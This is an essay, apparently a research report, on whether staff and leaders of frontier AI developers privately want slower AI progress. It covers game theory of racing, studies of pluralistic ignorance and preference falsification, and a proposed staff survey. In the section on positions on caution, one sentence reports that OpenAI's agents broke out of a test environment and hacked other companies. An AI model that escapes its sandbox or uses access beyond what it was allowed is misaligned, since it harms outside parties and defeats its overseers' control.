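# Revealing Hidden Preferences for Caution Among Frontier AI Developers

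## What counts as a hidden preference for caution

A person or company has a hidden preference for caution if they want AI development to go more slowly than their public conduct suggests. Such preferences matter most among frontier developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI models and the people who work for them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* names Google DeepMind (co-founded by Demis Hassabis), OpenAI (led by Sam Altman) and Anthropic (led by Dario Amodei) as the three leading competitors. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also compete at or near the frontier.

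People inside these companies see one risk up close, because AI models now do much of the work of building AI models. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, and that the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If models come to design their own successors (recursive self-improvement), their capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Some developers therefore favor pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without necessarily stopping.

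Two people who both say they favor pacing may have very different amounts of it in mind, because pacing can take quite different forms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists four from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is a temporary pause during which all computing power serves customers. The second reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. In the group's example, these shares are 70% and 25%, which leaves 5% for everything else. The third is a nine-month lag on the models that a company uses for AI research, and the fourth is a cap on each company's progress of about 1% a month.

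### Four positions on caution

Supporting the development of tools to slow AI progress does not commit anyone to using them. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools. An employee could sign it while thinking that today's pace is fine. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need to pace "at some point in the future". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a hardware version, a "pause button" made of controls on computing power that governments and companies would build before anyone decides to use it.

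A commitment to slow down if rivals do is stronger, but conditional. In January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company joined, and he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

It is rarer for a developer to slow down now regardless of what its rivals do, and the examples so far are small. Altman said that a July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The lag in the AI Futures Project's example is about twenty times as long as that wait. Readers can also easily mistake a conditional position for an unconditional one.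 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace", but the only step Anthropic took alone in that essay was to admit outside evaluators. The limits on pace depended on coordination with other companies and governments.

Stopping AI development is a separate demand from slowing it, and people who want to slow down may reject stopping outright. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver needs to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development before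 anyone trains a dangerous system, and restricting research too.

These positions can't be neatly ranked by how cautious they are. A halt under a treaty depends on other countries, while a 14-day wait is brief but unconditional. Anyone writing a survey question or pledge therefore has to specify how much slowing it means and who else must join, and to distinguish pacing from regulation. Axios found that the chiefs of the three leading companies agree on outside testing before release. But such testing could delay a launch without slowing the research behind it.

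### What people want, what they say and what they think others want

A private preference is what a person or company would choose if speaking and acting carried no penalty. An expressed preference is what they say they want. A conditional preference is a wish to slow down provided that named others do too.

A preference for caution can be hidden by what someone says or by how they act. An engineer might want a slower pace but tell her manager that the schedule looks fine. A company that races because its rivals do may say openly that it would slow down if they did too, but outsiders who judge it only by its conduct can't distinguish it from a company that wants maximum speed.

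Beliefs about other people matter as much as the preferences themselves. Imagine eight colleagues in a Friday meeting that drags on until six. All eight would like to stop at five, and each supposes that the other seven find the last hour useful. What one person thinks the others think is a second-order belief, and here all eight people have it wrong. (Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not.)

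Suppose one of them takes a secret vote and emails the result to each colleague separately. Everybody's second-order belief is now correct, but nobody stands up at five o'clock, because nobody can tell whether the others have read the email. If she instead reads the result aloud at the table, everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. This common knowledge lets all eight leave together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

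### When is it enough to reveal a preference?

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered, with A's number first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 0, *T* |
| **A races** | *T*, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do better if both slow than if both race, and a company that slows alone gets nothing. Their incentives then depend on *T*, the payoff from racing while the other company slows, which game theorists call the temptation.

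If *T* is 6, this is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. Each company will want to slow if it expects its rival to slow, since 8 beats 6, and to race if it expects its rival to race, since 4 beats 0. Either outcome, both slowing or both racing, can last because neither company gains by switching alone. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 8*p* to A and racing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. B makes the same calculation about A, so if each is more than two-thirds confident that the other will slow, both slow without any fine or regulator.

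If *T* is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a company a higher payoff whether its rival slows (10 against 8) or races (4 against 0), so no value of *p* makes slowing the better choice. Even if both companies knew that they each preferred a joint slowdown to a race, they would still have reason to race unless the payoffs changed. For example, a rule that reduced a lone racer's payoff by 4 would lower *T* to 6 and turn the situation into an assurance game.

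Even in the easier game, announcing caution doesn't automatically produce trust. A company that secretly intends to race gets 6 if its rival slows and only 4 if its rival races, so it too has a reason to say it will slow down.

Frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather win alone than slow down together, and in an assurance game if each would rather slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the popular answer, a prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. Both points are equally true of an assurance game. The literature is divided on which outcome developers would prefer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes, in order to dispute it, the view that racing is the best choice for each side whatever the other does. *The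 Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about rival states, argues that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

For companies, Anthropic's June essay contains evidence for both readings. Anthropic expects it would slow down if others verifiably did, which suggests a *T* below 8. But Anthropic also warns of an enormous incentive to defect quietly, because whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Most likely, *T* depends on verification, and is high when a company can race in secret but much lower when rivals would notice and start racing again.

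A race can also be what game theorists call Deadlock, which has no dilemma because both sides prefer racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses Deadlock payoffs in each round, so two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Mutual caution comes out ahead only because unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss, so caution is better when the risk exceeds about 13%. The exact figure depends on the setup, but in general a developer who thinks the risk is small enough is in Deadlock and has no preference for caution to reveal.

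### Four explanations of silence

If most of the staff at a frontier developer say nothing in favor of slowing down, their silence could have quite different causes, which call for different remedies.

People may misjudge their colleagues, as in the Friday meeting. The remedy is for somebody to ask everyone in confidence and then publish the results so that everyone knows everyone else has seen them. This takes few resources and could work quickly.

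An engineer may know that her team agrees with her and still fear that speaking up will hurt her chances of promotion. If such pressure leads her to state a view she doesn't hold, that is preference falsification, and a published survey won't help her much. She needs anonymity, legal protection or enough fellow signers that nobody can single her out. The July statement hints at such fears. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied its list of signers on July 28 and counted 267 anonymous people among 1,134, or about 24%. This is weak evidence, since some people withhold their names because they dislike publicity.

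Social pressure can also lead people to express more caution than they privately feel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries about job candidates who praise Anthropic's safety practices mainly to fit in, and so give other companies a false impression of what recruits care about. Where that happens, fewer people would express caution anonymously than publicly.

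Competition may block action even when everyone knows everyone else's views. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes how each company can slow itself but not the others, so a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Investors in these companies have also already bet on speed. Countries face a similar limit. Amodei argues that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead, and the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at only four to eight months. More disclosure does little to solve these problems, except perhaps by building support for a rule. The remedy has to change the incentive for racing alone, through an agreement that rivals can verify or through law.

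For company leaders, competition became the more plausible explanation in September, because the heads of four rival companies had by then publicly endorsed a slower pace and could hardly be unaware of each other's stated views. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that a refusal would expose their talk as a bid for regulatory capture (rules that favor the companies they govern) or an election-season ploy. But a refusal would not establish either motive, because slowing alone has a payoff of 0 in both games above, so a company with a sincere conditional preference would refuse too.

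Finally, there may be no hidden majority. Perhaps most staff are silent because they are content with the pace. The July statement can't rule this out. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many signatures by July 29, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a later total of 1,386. But the signers chose themselves, the list doesn't count people who read the statement and declined, and the request was to prepare the means of slowing down rather than for a slowdown itself. If there is no hidden majority, no device for revealing preferences will help, and those who want a slowdown must persuade people or win legislation. A good device has to be able to show that there is no hidden majority, which a pledge drive that runs until it reaches its target can't do.

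Several of these explanations could hold at once, for different groups. Research engineers might misjudge one another's views, while their chief executives understand each other well but can't slow down because of competition. We can sometimes tell the explanations apart by seeing what gets people to speak. If they start to speak after an accurate survey comes out, they had probably misjudged their colleagues. If they speak only when they can do so anonymously, they more likely feared the consequences of speaking openly. If they speak freely but development doesn't slow, either competition is preventing them from slowing down or they didn't mean what they said.

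### The events of 2026 in outline

- **January:** Hassabis and Amodei say at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace, but that it would take coordination or an enforceable agreement, according to a World Economic Forum transcript.
- **June 4:** Anthropic writes that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.
- **July 28:** Employees of several frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
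- **September 12:** Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse a slower pace within nine hours of one another.
- **November 30:** Amodei announces the 14-day wait and, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports, discloses a training delay.

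## Checking whether people misjudge their colleagues

Staff who want a slower pace may keep quiet because they think few of their colleagues agree with them. Researchers can check whether they are wrong by surveying each person on their own view and on what percentage of the group they think shares it. If 70% of a group hold a view and the average guess is 40%, the perception gap is 30 percentage points.

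Researchers have found that students, married men and members of the public misjudged their peers' views. None of the studies described here asked AI company staff what they think their colleagues believe, so the claim that AI developers misjudge one another is still an extrapolation from other groups.

### From fraternities to boardrooms

The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described this problem in 1931 and called it pluralistic ignorance. According to Pacific Standard's *Alone With Everyone Else*, students at Syracuse University generally did not object to opening the segregated fraternities and dormitories to minorities, but believed that other students did.

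Prentice and Miller (1993) found a similar pattern in attitudes to drinking at Princeton, in studies that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs. They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. Students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. The gap appeared again in a second survey, of 242 students, which varied whether they answered about themselves or others first. A third survey asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs. Those who thought their view differed from the norm took less action over the ban and felt more alienated.

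Mistaken beliefs about a group can also change the people who hold them. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) describes another of the Princeton studies, in which Prentice and Miller telephoned 25 women and 25 men in September and again in December. By December the men's own attitudes had moved toward the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's had not. If something similar happens at an AI company, engineers who arrive wanting a slower pace may come to like the pace they think everyone else wants. So even if a survey finds no gap among long-serving staff, there may have been one earlier.

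Experienced professionals can make the same mistake. Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board without being among its managers, at more than 200 midsized public corporations. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they concluded that pluralistic ignorance is one reason boards persist with poor strategies. Directors with doubts hear nobody else object and take the silence for agreement. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* proposes a similar explanation for why securities analysts keep praising companies that buy back their own shares. Each analyst may underestimate how many others share their reservations. Both groups are more like the staff of an AI company than surveyed students are, although outside directors see far less of one another than engineers on the same team do.

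Anyone running such a survey has to compare people's guesses with the true average of their colleagues' views. Comparing each person's guess with their own view can mislead, because people can differ from the majority and know it. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* provides an example. About 4,600 employees rated their agreement with several workplace norms from 1 to 4, and then estimated how far most employees agreed. On preventing short-time work (temporarily reduced hours), supervisors' guesses exceeded their own views by 0.45 points, and other employees' guesses exceeded theirs by only 0.33. The supervisors' gap was larger because they agreed less with the norm themselves, not because they were worse judges. The two groups' guesses were almost identical, at 3.22 and 3.24, and both were about a third of a point above the true average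 of 2.88.

### What people do once they know the truth

The best evidence on correcting such beliefs comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew about half of the others in his session. Each man answered anonymously on his phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the other 29 agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

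The researchers next showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen no figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came mostly from men who hadn't overestimated support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had overestimated it, sign-ups slipped from 31% to 28%, which could easily be chance. (The difference between the two groups' responses could also be chance, so the study is only suggestive about who responds to a correction.)

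Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Among those who had seen the true figure, 16% said that their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was also higher, at 6% compared with 1%. The share whose wives were employed outside the home was 9% compared with 7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study. A husband can fill in a sign-up form by himself, but his wife's employment also depends on an employer.

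Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the information's effect on women, through a Saudi survey company that was hiring interviewers. The company offered about 300 women a choice between telephoning from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This information raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do it from 15% to 26%.

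Each man in Riyadh saw the figure on his own phone, so the experiment corrected his belief about other men's views without creating common knowledge. That was enough to change behavior, because a man deciding whether to sign up his wife only needs to think that his neighbors won't disapprove, whether or not they sign up their own wives. An engineer deciding whether to tell her manager that she favors pacing is in a similar position. But a company benefits from slowing down only if its rivals slow down too. Correcting beliefs should therefore change what staff say more than how fast a company moves.

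Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured what people believe about others. Corrections moved beliefs in the intended direction in every study but one, and in about 40% of the studies they moved beliefs at least halfway to the truth. Conduct was harder to shift. The reviewers compared studies by a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their conduct among those who could still change it. When everyone in the informed group and nobody in the comparison group gets the information, the formula is

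(*I* − *U*) / (1 − *U*),

where *I* is the share of informed people who act and *U* is the share of uninformed people who do. For the sign-ups in Riyadh, this is (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11%.

About a third of the studies had persuasion rates above 10%, and the vast majority of those measured conduct immediately after the correction. Many studies that measured it later found moderate effects or almost none. The delay may not be the only reason, since those studies were more often about politics. The Saudi study is a partial exception. By the same formula, its persuasion rate after several months was still about 11% for job applications, but only about 2% for employment.

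Attempts to reduce student drinking have had mixed results too. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had one group of new students discuss how their classmates misjudge one another and another group discuss how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. But *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners*, which briefly reviews this work, cites a failed replication as well as studies in which accurate information about classmates reduced harmful drinking.

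The format of the correction may also matter. Three of the five largest changes in belief that Bursztyn and Yang found came from stories, training or direct experience, although only six studies had tried such methods. An AI company that surveys its staff might therefore correct more misperceptions by discussing the results in team meetings than by emailing a chart. In a meeting, everyone would also see that their colleagues had heard the results.

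People can also discover too late that others agree with them, or the discovery can start a fight. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a group called PEERS, where one board member finally objected to unlawful conduct and several others quickly agreed with her. The turmoil that followed started the group's collapse.

### Do people simply guess toward the middle?

The largest surveys of this kind, and the sharpest criticism of them, concern climate change. For the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. In every country, the average guess was below the share who said yes. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular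 climate policy support* found that 80–90% of Americans underestimated support for major climate policies, and that most thought only a minority supported them when a majority did.

In the Gallup data, people whose guess was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to say they would contribute themselves. If higher guesses caused the greater willingness, closing the 26-point gap would add about 12 points to the share of people willing to contribute. But people's own willingness may instead raise their guesses, because people tend to assume that others in their group share their views. Carbon Brief's headline, *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, is also cautious.

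The gaps may also come partly from how people guess. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to answer near the middle of the scale. If the true figure is 85%, there is more room to guess too low than too high, so uncertainty alone can make guesses too low on average. For a view that only 15% of people hold, it can make them too high. Carbon Brief describes survey results that fit this pattern, in which people overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones.

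*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* tested this in five experiments with 5,081 participants. People underestimated the broad support for climate action, as in earlier studies, but overestimated how many others donated money or engaged politically, which few people do. Ordinary reasoning about uncertain proportions could explain both errors, even if people have no particular difficulty judging what others think.

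If people start from 50% and move only part of the way to the truth, their average guess can't fall below 50% when the true share is above it. This habit can therefore explain a gap of at most the true share minus 50 percentage points.

| Group and view | True share | Average guess | Gap in points | Largest gap from drifting toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in Riyadh sessions: women should be allowed to work outside the home | 87% | 63% | 24 | 37 |
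| Married Saudi men aged 18–45, surveyed online: same view | 84% | 56% | 28 | 34 |
| People in 125 countries: would give 1% of income | 69% | 43% | 26 | 19 |

Drift toward 50% could explain the whole gap in either Saudi sample, but not the gap in the climate survey, where the average guess is below 50% and the true figure is above it. Drift could still explain that gap if people start from a figure other than 50%. For example, someone who assumes that few people willingly give away money might start from 30%, and then a guess of 43% would be a step toward the truth. But if any starting point is allowed, the theory can fit almost any gap, so a survey needs an independent way to find out where people start.

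Bursztyn and Yang offer broader evidence that the errors are real. If drift toward the middle were the main cause, guesses should be most accurate when the truth is near the middle, but the studies they reviewed showed no such pattern. The errors also did not shrink when researchers paid people for accuracy. But Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge that journals may favor papers that find misperceptions, so the published record probably overstates how common large errors are.

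The wording of a question can change the size and even the direction of a gap. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* surveyed people in 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many of their compatriots think humans are the main cause of climate change, by as much as 12 points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by as much as 17 points in China. But people in China underestimated by 29 points how many of their compatriots think humans are partly responsible. Wording also affects the Saudi finding. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked students at King Saud University in Riyadh the original questions and largely reproduced the underestimate, but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects families.

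An error that comes from guesswork can still matter. Suppose an engineer will speak up only if she thinks two-thirds of her team agree with her. If 80% agree but she guesses 60%, she stays silent, whether she has a false impression of her colleagues or is just unsure. But the reason for her error affects what will help her. An accurate count should be enough if she is unsure, but she may not believe it if she has watched colleagues applaud every faster deadline.

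### How well do AI developers know one another's views?

People who build AI models talk about AI every day, and many publish their opinions, so their errors should be smaller than those of strangers guessing about a whole country. The Saudi data support this. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed another 703 men, the average gap was 4 points among those who very often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and 40 points among those who very rarely did. In Riyadh, men who knew more people in the room also guessed more accurately.

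There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, silence may be a result of misjudgment as well as a cause, since someone who wrongly expects disapproval has a reason to avoid the subject. Second, how often people discuss the particular question matters more than how often they talk. Two engineers can talk for hours about how to train a model without either learning whether the other wishes the company would train it more slowly. The men in Riyadh knew half of the people in the room, and their guesses were still off by 24 points on average.

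Published opinions can also mislead, because the people who post are rarely typical. An engineer who reads ten impassioned posts by colleagues may overestimate how many others agree. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't help much either, because an employee can't tell from the list of signers whether a tenth of her department agrees or most of it.

Staff at other companies are harder to judge than one's own colleagues. Bursztyn and Yang found that people judge members of their own group more accurately than outsiders, and that guesses about outsiders are more scattered and more lopsided. People also tended to assume that outsiders hold the opposite of their own view. If that carries over to AI, cautious staff at one company will think staff at rival companies are more reckless than they really are. That mistake would be especially damaging because a conditional preference for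 pacing depends on what rivals will do. However, the evidence comes mostly from American Democrats and Republicans, who have far more reason to misjudge each other than two groups of engineers who may have worked together at a previous company. Staff probably judge other departments at their own company less accurately than their own department but more accurately than other companies.

The best prediction is that people misjudge their teammates' views slightly, those of other departments more, and those of other companies most. Going by the climate experiments, staff might also underestimate how many colleagues favor a coordinated slowdown but overestimate how many would give up a promotion or refuse a project to help bring one about. A pledge drive that corrected only the first error could leave its organizers expecting more people to act than actually would.

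### A survey that could find out

A survey could test these predictions with a few questions, if it were confidential enough for people to answer honestly. The questions below are one possible version.

1. "Should the leading AI companies all improve their most capable models more slowly than they do now, if each could verify that the others were doing so?"
2. "Out of 100 people at this company who answer this survey, how many will say yes to that question?"
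3. "Out of 100 people who answer it at [a named rival], how many will say yes?"
4. "How often do you discuss this question with colleagues?"

The first question includes the condition because people who want a joint slowdown may oppose slowing alone. The second and third are about people who answer the survey, since the organizers will know only their views. Asking about all employees instead could make guesses look too low when they are too high. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 respond, and 300 of those say yes. If the average guess about all employees is 45%, it looks 30 points too low compared with the 75% of respondents who said yes. But if none of the 600 who didn't respond would have said yes, the true share of the whole company is 30%, and the guess is 15 points too high. This was hardly a problem in Riyadh, because the men were guessing about people in the same room.

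To check for drift toward the middle, the organizers can add questions about ordinary matters, including some proposals that most staff favor and some that few do. Suppose that 80% of staff favor pacing and the average guess is 60%, while 20% want to move the office and the average guess is 40%. Both guesses are a third of the way from 50% to the truth, so the guess about pacing is no further off than the guess about the office. If the average guess about pacing were 35% instead, drift toward the middle couldn't explain it, and the organizers would have good evidence that staff misjudge one another about pacing in particular.

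They could also show the result first to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, as in the Riyadh experiment. Everyone would then get the chance to do something that takes a little effort, such as volunteering to help draft a proposal to management on pacing. Comparing the two groups again three months later would show whether any effect lasts. But if employees talk to each other, the other half will soon learn the result, and the later comparison will understate the effect.

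The organizers should promise in advance to publish the result whatever it is, even though a lower figure than people expected may discourage those who favor pacing.

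## Working out what it costs to speak up

An accurate survey can correct an engineer's beliefs about her colleagues, but she may still keep quiet if she thinks speaking openly would lose her a promotion. The best-known theory of how people weigh such risks is preference falsification, developed by the economist Timur Kuran. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) used the idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people who had worked to bring them about. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) extended it to other subjects, including India's caste system.

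### Outcome, reputation and self-expression

In the 1995 version, a person deciding what to say considers how much she wants the outcome, what others will think of her, and how much she values saying what she believes. Kuran calls these intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* gives the example of somebody who wants a policy of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, but whom others would think best of if he said 70. If he cares little about his reputation, he says 30. If he doesn't expect to change the outcome and cares little about expressing himself, he says 70. Otherwise he probably says something in between.

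In the 1989 version, a citizen deciding whether to protest can ignore the outcome, because one person among millions has almost no effect on whether a government falls. She only has to weigh her reputation against the discomfort of hiding her view. That discomfort helps explain who changes sides and when. Some of the Shah of Iran's supporters held out, at great risk to themselves, even after he had fallen. If people cared only about rewards and punishments, all his supporters would have deserted him as soon as it was in their interest.

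Suppose that speaking up for pacing would cost an engineer 10 units of reputation if she were alone, and nothing if everyone else were already speaking. If *s* is the share already speaking, her loss is 10(1 − *s*). Expressing her view is worth 4 units to her, so she speaks once

4 ≥ 10(1 − *s*),

which means once *s* reaches 0.6. This share is her threshold. The units are invented, but they show how her threshold responds when her circumstances change.

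| Circumstances | Cost of speaking | Value of speaking | She speaks once the share reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10(1 − *s*) | 4 | 60% |
| Colleagues disapprove half as much | 5(1 − *s*) | 4 | 20% |
| She has a little influence on the outcome | 10(1 − *s*) | 4 + 2 | 40% |
| Her contract adds a fixed penalty of 5 | 5 + 10(1 − *s*) | 4 | never |

Influence belongs in the table because an AI company is much smaller than a country. Rasmusen objects that members of small groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the outcome. Kuran's model also allows for differences in influence, giving a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region. If a senior researcher thinks she has a 2% chance of bringing about a slowdown she values at 100 units, that adds 2 units to the value of speaking.

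Unlike disapproval, the fixed penalty doesn't shrink as others speak up. Even if all her colleagues spoke, the engineer would still lose 5 units to gain 4, so they can't persuade her to join them until someone removes the clause.

### How one person can decide between silence and a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person.

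The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, 49.5 and 49.51. Someone who saw only the outcomes might still call one crowd radical and the other placid, although the crowds differ by only one person in 100.

A second person willing to act alone would restore the cascade. Two people would then act immediately, the two whose threshold is 2 would join them, and everyone else would follow. An organizer who suspects such a gap can therefore recruit several people to speak first, or arrange for many to speak at the same time.

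Kuran proposes a measure of how ready a silent group is for a cascade, which subtracts the movement's tipping point from the share of the group that eventually joins. In two of his examples nobody speaks, so an outsider who listened could not tell the groups apart. In the first, any movement dies out unless people expect more than 50% of the group to join. Past that point it grows to 80%, so the group scores 0.3. In the second, the tipping point is only 20% and the movement then grows to include everyone, so the group scores 0.8.

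A group near its tipping point can start to move because people come to expect more support, or because they have less to lose by speaking up. Stronger private views are a less reliable trigger, and they matter most when they arise in the person the others are waiting for. In Kuran's 1989 model, stronger views alone can't start a cascade, because even the most committed people may refuse to go first. *The ‘Velvet Revolution’ and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg, 1999) describes a later ten-person example of Kuran's in which they can. One woman turns against the government after an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, which may be enough to set off a revolution.

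Two AI companies whose staff hold nearly identical views on pacing could therefore behave quite differently. Staff at one might publish an open letter with hundreds of signatures, while staff at the other say nothing. That silence wouldn't mean they were happier with the pace. To predict which company will stay quiet, a survey would need to ask staff both what they think and how many colleagues would have to speak up before they did.

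### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the theory to the fall of communism. He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The governments looked invincible, which gave people another reason to hide what they thought. Once enough people lost their fear of speaking, opposition could grow very quickly.

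According to *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's review of Kuran's book in The New Republic, Kuran argues that brute force doesn't fully explain the long silence. Communist states often had far too few resources to rule by terror alone, so they also depended on people joining organizations they abhorred and cheering speakers they despised. When visible opposition began to rise, the pressure reversed, and supporting the old order became embarrassing. A year later, a Hungarian remarked that you couldn't find a communist anywhere.

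Some governments had evidence of what their citizens thought and kept it secret. *Now out of Never* cites Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion, which carried a reminder to researchers in every issue that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". An AI company that surveys its staff and shows the results only to executives leaves the staff just as uninformed about each other's views.

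Czechoslovakia also had something close to Granovetter's two crowds. Saxonberg writes that demonstrations of around 10,000 people in Prague in 1988 did not set off a wider revolt, while a rally with only a few thousand more, 15 months later, led to the fall of the regime. He interviewed former student leaders and activists, and concluded that their main problem was communication. They could not reward workers who joined the general strike or punish those who didn't, but they could tell them that the police had beaten peaceful demonstrators and that the crowds were growing. Factory guards often turned the students away until the students started bringing famous actors with them.

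The cascades did not last, which is hard to explain with threshold models. If each new demonstrator makes it safer for the next to join, numbers should keep rising, but in East Germany they fell suddenly after early November. The opening of the Berlin Wall may have left people with less to demand. Saxonberg suspects the novelty also wore off, since his interviewees remembered student activity in Czechoslovakia dropping sharply after three or four weeks. Similarly, staff who sign a statement about pacing in an exciting week may lose interest before anyone asks them to do more.

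### Enforcing a norm that one dislikes

People who hide their views sometimes punish others for expressing the same views. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, produced this behavior in two laboratory experiments, one using a wine tasting and the other the evaluation of an academic text. Some participants gave in to social pressure to agree with a group, then publicly criticized a lone dissenter. The researchers argue that conformists do this to prove they meant what they said. The tactic seems to work, since observers in a third study took such criticism as a sign of real conviction.

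The New Republic recounts how the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak over *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired both him and the novel. Kuran similarly argues that India's caste system survives because even the lower castes punish members who defy it.

A manager at an AI company who mocks a cautious colleague might privately share the colleague's worries. Everyone who hears the mockery is misled about the manager's views but correctly learns that speaking up draws ridicule. If the mockery doubles the engineer's loss from speaking alone to 20 units, her threshold for speaking up rises from 60% to 80%. False enforcement can also happen where caution is the respectable position and staff scold a colleague who wants to move faster.

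Nobody has shown that false enforcement happens at AI companies. An engineer with a career to protect has much more at stake than the laboratory participants did, so it could be more common at work. But people who have worked together for years may be better at telling when a colleague is pretending.

### When the evidence comes too late

Theories of hidden preferences can become circular. Saxonberg objects that a threshold theorist can explain a successful revolution by saying that thresholds fell, and a failed one by saying that they didn't fall enough. Someone convinced that most AI staff secretly want to slow down could make the same mistake by treating a long list of signers as proof that this majority exists and a short list as proof that staff are afraid to sign.

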